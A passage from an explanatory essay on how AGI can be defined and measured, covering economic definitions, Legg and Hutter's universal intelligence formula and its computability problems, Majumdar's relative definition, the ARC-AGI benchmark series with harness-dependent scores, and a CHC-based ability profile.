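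Under the April terms, a court needs only the date and the payment records to decide whether a right has ended, not expert evidence on the nature of intelligence. Both companies know years in advance when each right ends and can plan for it. Neither can change those dates by announcing or disputing a breakthrough.

To get this certainty, the companies gave up a clause that Huxiu describes as a safeguard for the charter's commitment to making AGI benefit everyone. In Huxiu's account, the clause stopped a single company from owning the technology once it became important enough. A fixed date can't do this, because the licence ends in 2032 whether or not OpenAI builds AGI. Microsoft would have kept it for six more years even if OpenAI had built AGI in May 2026. OpenAI was also giving the term less weight elsewhere. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles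 that Sam Altman published in April were less about a future AGI than the 2018 charter was, and more about present questions of power.

### For and against economic definitions

The best reason to define AGI by work is that many people's hopes and worries about AI concern work. A government planning unemployment benefits needs to know which jobs machines can do, and learns little from hearing that a model can solve puzzles or pass as human for five minutes.

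Good results in paid work are also hard to fake for long. A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar questions, but a business that uses the model to keep its accounts for a year will find out whether they balance. Customers bring problems that no test designer thought of. A developer can still distort the evidence for a while, for instance by selling its system below cost or by having people quietly correct the system's mistakes.

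The main objection is that economic results depend on more than ability. They also depend on prices, as the town's bookkeepers found, and on the law. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, a system that chooses drugs better than any doctor still won't write any prescriptions. Adoption also takes time, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology saves them money. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely to be adding staff, so even a very capable system might not lead to job losses.

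People could keep their jobs even if machines outperformed them at everything. Foresight Institute explains this with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI is twice as good as people at bookkeeping and ten times as good at designing drugs, but a shortage of chips limits how many copies can run. Their owner will earn more by using every copy to design drugs, so people will keep doing the bookkeeping. Anyone who saw people still doing that work would conclude that the AI wasn't good enough at it.

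The charter's wording partly avoids this problem, because "outperform" refers to what a system can do, whether or not anybody uses it. But to measure ability separately from adoption, a tester has to take tasks out of the economy and set them under controlled conditions, as GDPval does. The test then has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, including that instructions are clear and mistakes have no consequences. Making the test more realistic also makes its result depend more on customers, managers and regulators.

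Cotra accepts that dependence in an alternative milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair power stations, make chips and operate the robots that do both. The ability alone wouldn't be enough, because people might never have put AI in charge of the power stations. Cotra doesn't regard this as a fault, since she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. Her milestone avoids any argument over wages or the meaning of "most", but nobody could run the decisive test, so a judge would have to estimate how many of the remaining human jobs the machines could take over.

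## Universal intelligence: a mathematical definition that cannot be computed

Economic definitions of AGI depend on wages, laws and the people a machine competes with, but a mathematical definition can leave these out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person. The formula requires no human judge or human standard of comparison. But nobody can calculate the score exactly. The score also depends on a choice of computer, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one.

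Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. In their view, these definitions shared the idea of an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula expresses that idea mathematically.

### From the phrase to the formula

An environment is any task or situation that responds to what the agent does. In each round it sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, one head is the most likely result, so the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and may change the guess.

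The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but the reward can be for many things, such as winning at chess, solving a puzzle or getting out of a maze. A game that went on forever could give unlimited reward, which would make totals impossible to compare. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game would qualify if its prize shrank quickly enough, for instance if it started at half a dollar and halved each round.

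The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent |
| μ (mu) | One environment |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, in bits |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment |
| Σ (sigma) | Add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate |
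| Υ(π) (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |

To score an agent, one would multiply its expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, then add up the results.

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A tiny program can print a trillion zeros by repeating one instruction, so that string has low complexity. A trillion random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. For an environment, K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simulating noughts and crosses takes a short program, while simulating a realistic city takes a very long one.

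An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. Their weights add up to at most 1.

The weights are larger for simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect the next to be 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward people for using Occam's razor, and the weights reward any agent for doing the same.

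An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is high, but an agent can do nothing and still score perfectly.

### How different agents would score

Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low. It would collect most of the reward available for chess, but chess has only a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A program that simply records which action has produced the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments.

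AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because it also depends on K. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from our senses, so they thought our score might not be high compared with some learning programs' scores.

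The formula fully specifies the distribution of tasks, but not what to compare a system against or what score it must reach. Even if someone could calculate them, the scores would only rank systems, and someone would still have to decide where AGI begins.

The score also doesn't depend on how an agent works. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a huge table, would count as highly intelligent if its table covered enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well the machine performs. François Chollet's alternative, the basis of the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system learns new tasks.

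*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The weights matter to anyone who wants to use a machine. Simulating a hospital, for example, would take a very long program, so a machine's performance in one would hardly affect its score.

### Why nobody can calculate K

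A tester can show that a program prints a given string by running it, but it is hard to show that no shorter program prints the same string. The tester could try running every shorter program, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A program still running after a year may eventually stop with the right string, or it may run forever.

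No method, however clever, can calculate K for every string. Suppose a program could. A second program could contain it and use it to check all strings in order until it finds one with a complexity of more than a million bits, then print that string. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long in total. But a complexity of more than a million bits means that no program that short can print the string. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

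The first million digits of π look random, but a short program can generate them. A tester who didn't recognise the digits would greatly overestimate their complexity.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem and called their proposal a definition, not a practical test. They compared it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter therefore preferred to keep the ideal definition and look for better tests.

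This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it means the formula is not an operational definition, because nobody can carry out the procedure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". A computer with unlimited time could get closer and closer to the true score, but it would not give a tester an exact score after any finite time.

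### Why the choice of computer matters

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A task that takes five lines in one language may take fifty in another, so the formula needs a "reference machine", a fixed computer that runs all the programs.

The choice of machine hardly matters for K when the object is complex enough. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a translator. A thousand extra bits are negligible for something with a complexity of a billion bits. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

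This can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A is good at a maze, agent B is good at a memory game, and they do equally well everywhere else.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the maze | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected reward in the memory game | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score if the maze takes 2 bits and the game 4 | 0.2375 | 0.125 |
| Score if the maze takes 4 bits and the game 2 | 0.10625 | 0.21875 |

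An environment with a 2-bit program gets a weight of 1/4, and one with a 4-bit program gets 1/16. On the first machine, A's score from these two environments is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2375, nearly twice B's. Another machine might have a built-in instruction for memory games and none for mazes. If that swaps the two program lengths, B's score is about twice A's, although neither agent has changed.

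Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple, and suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It used a slightly different version of the formula, with a larger class of environments and less weight on rewards in the distant future.

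They proved that for any AIXI agent, some reference machine gives it a score as close to 0 as one likes while the best possible score is close to 1. The proof starts with AIXI's first action, such as going left. In one possible environment, going left leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99.

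They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, such as doing nothing, but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it. If this environment has enough weight, the best strategy is to follow the policy for as long as it can be expected to bring even a small reward.

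The same trick works against AIXI. For any machine a tester uses for scoring, an AIXI agent designed for some other machine scores close to the minimum. If agents run for a fixed number of rounds, a suitable reference machine can give them all the same score by making their rewards independent of what they do.

These results rule out any guarantee that holds for every reference machine, but they don't show that two ordinary machines would give different rankings of two ordinary agents. The proofs use contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter think should count as unnatural.

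There is no accepted definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for one based on how easily universal machines can simulate one another. He hoped to find a stable probability for each machine, but no such set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

Requiring short translators might not exclude the bad machines either. If the machine that punishes departures from a policy is designed so that an agent should follow the policy whenever the expected reward for doing so is above 0.01, it needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. A translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but that can be as short as "do nothing".

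Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had helped to invent it. In practice, choosing a reference machine means choosing a task distribution. Anyone who defines AGI by a list of jobs or a weighting of human abilities must also choose one, but can at least explain the choice in terms of what people need.

### A test that can stop at any time

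In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the idea into a test that a person, an ape or a program could take. Hernández-Orallo had already helped to develop the C-test, which consists of letter series of known complexity. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while harder series have a complexity of 14 or more. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But other researchers then found that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which suggested that a set of puzzles was too narrow a test for machines.

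Legg and Hutter's formula covers more than puzzles, but it has practical faults besides K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight, so nearly the whole score comes from trivial tasks. Many environments also can't distinguish good agents from bad ones, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

The two researchers replaced K with a measure that includes time. It adds the length of the program to the logarithm of its longest response time over a set number of rounds. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. This makes the search for the simplest program finite. Once a tester has found a program with a complexity of 30, a 25-bit program can have a lower complexity only if it always responds in fewer than 32 steps, so the tester can stop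 running it if a response takes 32 steps.

They also restricted the environments. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must earn 0 on average. At every point, the agent's actions must still be able to affect its reward.

The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent a millionth of a second in each. After every environment the time limit grows by half, and the complexity rises or falls with the agent's reward. An agent that earns 0.4 at a complexity of 10 moves up to 12, and one that earns −0.4 drops to 8. No environment appears twice. The first rounds are too short for a person to react, but the limit reaches about a second after 34 increases and two minutes after 46. The score is the average reward. The tester can stop at any time, although a longer test is more reliable. An agent that deliberately earns negative rewards to get easier tasks lowers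 its own score.

These changes make the test possible to run, but it is no longer universal. It excludes situations where nothing the agent does can change the result, such as a hopeless position in draughts. An agent's speed now affects its score, especially in a short test, whereas Legg and Hutter ignored how long an agent takes to think. The score still depends on the reference machine, though less as the test gets longer. The score is also a plain average over environments that differ from one agent to the next, so it doesn't directly show how complex a task an agent can handle.

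The anYnt project, which developed the test, ran from September 2009 to December 2011 and included a comparison of people with a simple learning program, according to its website, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. The idea did not settle how to measure intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviewed six kinds of definition, including those based on reward, and complained that none is widely agreed on and most are impractical to test.

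### Majumdar's relative definition

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives up the search for one correct set of weights. On this account, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure performance, and the limits on computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. Most definitions of AGI omit these limits, although a system that fails a task in a minute may succeed given a week.

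A system then has to meet nine conditions. For breadth, it must have at least a given probability, such as 95%, of reaching a pass mark on a randomly drawn task. It must adapt during a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals without being reprogrammed, use tools well, estimate its own chances of success correctly and respect constraints. Majumdar doesn't require human-level performance, because people differ too much to provide a clear standard.

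As with the imaginary town's jobs, whether a system qualifies depends on how the tasks are weighted. If it has to qualify under every possible weighting, the result depends only on the task it performs worst.

Majumdar makes the stronger claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy the property. In the proof, a task that the system fails becomes more common. Suppose the breadth condition allows 5% failures and the system passes every task it currently gets. If a tester replaces 6% of those tasks with ones the system fails, it no longer qualifies.

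But the proof needs a shift larger than the permitted failure rate, so the change can't be arbitrarily small. If the tester replaced only 1% of the tasks, the failure rate would rise to 1% at most, which is within the limit. A tiny change is enough only for a system already close to the limit. For example, a system that fails 4.9% of its tasks would lose its status if the tester replaced a little over 0.1% of them. Any test with a sharp pass mark has this weakness, including a school exam. Majumdar's theorem on robustness contains a similar mistake, because it treats any chance of a worse result as a violation, even though the condition allows some.

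### Rice's theorem

Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI in general. The argument rests on a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no computable procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour.

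To see why, suppose that a checker could read the code of any program and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. Given a program that is AGI and any other program P, we could write an agent that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like the AGI. This agent is AGI if P finishes, but if P runs forever it never does anything, so it is not AGI. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved to be impossible.

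Majumdar concludes that an AI can't reliably certify itself either. Plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly, checking each time that its successor is still AGI, would then be "ill-posed".

The argument has a gap because Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents all have to keep to a budget. Suppose the budget is a million steps. A tester can run the new agent for that long, and if P hasn't finished by then, the agent has failed the task, even if P would have finished later. With a finite list of tasks, a tester could in principle run the agent on every one and count the failures. That might take far too long in practice, but Rice's theorem would not make it impossible.

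Even for programs without a budget, the theorem only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what a particular program does. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it stops, but a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" clearly will. A checker could also answer "don't know" in difficult cases. Likewise, an AI could test its successor on a sample of tasks, as a human tester would, without being able to judge every possible program.

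### What 300 tasks can establish

Suppose that a system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. If it actually failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

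The tester can do this calculation without knowing K or the system's code. It assumes that the tester draws the tasks independently, marks them correctly and tests the same system throughout. Testing with long tasks also takes a lot of work. If each of the 300 tasks takes a person a week, collecting one human result per task takes nearly six years of work.

A sample is much less useful in a borderline case. A tester needs roughly 27,000 tasks to tell a failure rate of 0.9% from one of 1.1% with no more than a 5% chance of error either way.

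The result also holds only for the distribution the tasks came from. If all 300 involve writing office documents, they are no evidence that the system can run a shop. A tester can allow for a limited difference between the test and real use. If the two distributions differ by at most 5%, in the sense Majumdar uses, a 1% failure rate in the test can rise to at most 6% in real use. But the tester must know how large the difference is, and nobody has a list of everything people will ask a general system to do over the next ten years.

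## ARC-AGI: intelligence as learning new tasks efficiently

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for untrained people and hard for AI. Its creator, the AI researcher François Chollet, wanted to measure how well a system learns new tasks rather than how well it performs tasks it has practised. Under his definition, a machine that looks up every reply in a huge table gets almost no credit for intelligence, though it gets full credit under Legg and Hutter's formula.

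### Why skill is poor evidence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can make a program skilled at any task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by feeding it more examples. His extreme example is a program that stores past situations with the right action for each, and in a new situation copies the action from the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well, although it hardly generalises.

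OpenAI Five came close to this in practice. It beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

Chess skill is a sign of wider ability in a person, who had to learn the game, but not in Deep Blue, which engineers programmed to play it. Chollet attributes the AI effect to confusing the intelligence of the engineers who wrote a chess program with the program they produced. In his view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

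Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". His formula takes a task's generalisation difficulty, which is how far the task goes beyond what a system has been prepared for. It divides this by the built-in knowledge and experience the system needs to reach a given level of skill. It then averages the results over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks we value more.

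Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the shortest program for the training examples needs another 300 bits to write it. The difficulty is 0.3. If the program for the examples already does the whole task, the difficulty is 0, and learning the task earns no credit. If one system learns the task with difficulty 0.3 from 10,000 bits of knowledge and experience, and another learns it equally well from a million, the first system is 100 times as intelligent on that task by this measure.

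Nobody can calculate these scores, because they depend on the length of the shortest program, which is Kolmogorov complexity again. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts this and chooses tasks that matter to people, since he regards human intelligence as specialised too. He compares it to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb mountains, but not survive on Venus.

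*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written partly as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Solving them requires only ideas that Chollet expects everyone to have, such as objects, simple geometry, and inside and outside.

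In one of the public puzzles, the solver sees several pairs of grids, each an input and its correct output. The first input is a six-by-six grid, black except for six green cells that touch only at their corners and enclose two black cells. In the output, those two cells are yellow and the rest of the grid is the same.

The rule that fits every pair is that black cells turn yellow when green completely encloses them. A solver might instead guess that a black cell turns yellow whenever it has green on its left and right, but in the larger examples some such cells stay black where the green line around them has a gap. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the entire output, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

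Every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't pass by memorising answers, and each puzzle gives too few examples for ordinary statistical training.

### From 20% to saturation

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2019 | 24 March 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Content | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with several interacting rules | Games without instructions |
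| Human results | Two people scored 97% and 98% | At least two people solved every puzzle | At least two people in ten finished every game |
| Usual time for a person | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | A few minutes, 20 at most |
| Best AI score by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI for five years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. ARC Prize (2024) announced that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during its 2024 contest.

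On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published a "breakthrough" result for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Its training data included most of the public practice puzzles, and therefore the format, but not the test puzzles. Earlier language models had made little progress on ARC despite enormous increases in size, so o3's result was good evidence that reasoning during the test improved performance in a way that increasing size alone had not.

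ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the rules harder. The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at $0.20 each, according to ARC Prize. Commercial models, which aren't bound by the contest's computing limits, improved much faster. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, the foundation announced on 4 December that four contest teams had passed the 85% target, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

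Some of this skill may have been acquired in the way Chollet warned about. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or by accident. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3, they gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. This shows that Gemini's training data included plenty of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much this raised the model's score.

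*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A result from the 2026 contest supports this. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after its makers trained it from scratch. It scored higher than the previous year's winner, though on a different set of puzzles, and it almost certainly can't do most of what a chatbot can.

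### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of that objection by changing the kind of task. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The standard prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't define winning. The agent has to find out what the keys do, work out the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the agent had to learn in earlier ones.

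There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, of which 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so training on the public games is less useful.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. For each level it finishes, the calculation is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. Testers stop the run at 50 actions. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating people is capped, so excellent play on a few levels can't make up for failing the others.

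Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every game. The human standard for the number of actions is the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out those who got stuck. An AI that matches this standard on every level has done better than many of the people tested.

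When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. An agent would score higher than that if it matched human efficiency on the first level of one five-level game in every ten games and completed no other levels. According to ARC Prize, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another on the same 55 hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference came from the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act.

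With the standard harness, a model keeps only its written notes from one turn to the next and loses its private reasoning. The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra explores, plans and takes notes under that constraint. Its notes were often very compact. In one game, it wrote a three-step plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms.

The second setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can still use earlier work. The 99.9% score measures Astra's performance with these features.

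With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It scored 98.6% in that run, while the 99.9% score came from a slightly lower reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and it acknowledged that Astra's result contradicted this forecast.

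Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result. The site also corrected a popular comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 was tested with the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high.

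### The model or the model with its harness

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company turned on retained reasoning and compression for GPT-5.6. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

ARC Prize originally published no official scores for models using special harnesses, because it thought a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". It also had evidence that the help a harness gives in one game doesn't transfer to others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

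Results on the public games are even less informative. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. They reran low-scoring games with a second model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% was on hidden games and the 100% was on public ones. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

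OpenAI's adapter differs from these because its memory features are meant for any long task. Chollet's argument suggests judging a harness by how much its makers knew about the test. If an engineer has studied the games and built a strategy for them into the software, part of the score reflects the engineer's work. A general memory contains no such strategy. People also keep their memories between moves, so in that respect, testing with the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them. It makes sense to credit the 99.9% to Astra and its memory software together, a combination that is also available to customers.

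The standard harness is still the better way to compare models from different companies, since it tests them all under the same conditions. The choice of harness can reverse the ranking, as these results from Faisal and ARC Prize show.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
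| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead in the first column and behind both OpenAI models in the second. Anyone who claims that a system has reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 has to specify which software the system includes.

Neither column measures everything in Chollet's formula. The score counts actions within a game, but not what the model learned beforehand. Hidden games only partly control for this, because a company could train a model on thousands of similar games of its own, and outsiders can't see whether it did. The score also leaves out money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a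 factor of more than 1,000.

### Moving the goalposts or closing the gaps

A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now have the same score, 98.5%. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated within eight months, at least for models with their own memory software. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that 99.9% was as much as the test could measure.

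ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, which much of real life lacks. According to Faisal, a fourth version should follow in early 2027.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and that definition has not changed with the scores. The 55 grid games are a small sample of those skills. ARC Prize can seem to be moving the goalposts because its tests have "AGI" in their name and it announces another each time machines pass one. But *ARC-AGI-3* described the series as a way to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and called that gap "definitionally a moving target", five months before Astra closed it on these games. ARC Prize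 therefore isn't changing the rules when it repeats, after machines pass a test, that the test was only partial.

The defence works only if the series can end. Chollet proposed an end point when o3's result came out in December 2024, saying that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The idea is clear, but it is a weak operational definition because it sets no limit on the search for such tasks. If designers find none in six months, there may be none left, or the designers may just have failed to think of one. A persistent designer could also keep finding obscure, minor tasks for decades while machines did nearly everything else better than people.

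The tasks meant to be easy for ordinary people have also been getting harder. A typical puzzle took people 30 seconds in the first version and five minutes in the second, and a game can stay in the third even if only two out of ten people finish it. The fourth version is supposed to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself, which no untrained member of the public could do in a testing centre. The foundation will still be measuring the gap it described if at least two out of ten ordinary people succeed at each new task. If only gifted inventors can pass, it will have changed whom it compares AI with, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be justified.

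## Scoring a profile of abilities against an educated adult

ARC-AGI mainly tests one ability, learning new tasks from a few examples. Other researchers prefer a profile, which gives a machine separate scores for many abilities. In October 2025, 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published such a profile in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. On its scale from 0 to 100%, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

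### Ten abilities from human psychology

The list of abilities is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory groups abilities by finding which test results rise and fall together across many people. People who can define rare words, for instance, also tend to know more history, so both fall under one broad ability, acquired knowledge. The theory has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities above them and the g factor at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it, according to Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

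The AGI definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points. Kevin McGrew, one of its 33 authors, had earlier published a list of 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the two lists and finds that the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
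| General knowledge | Get the top mark in American school exams on science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
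| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
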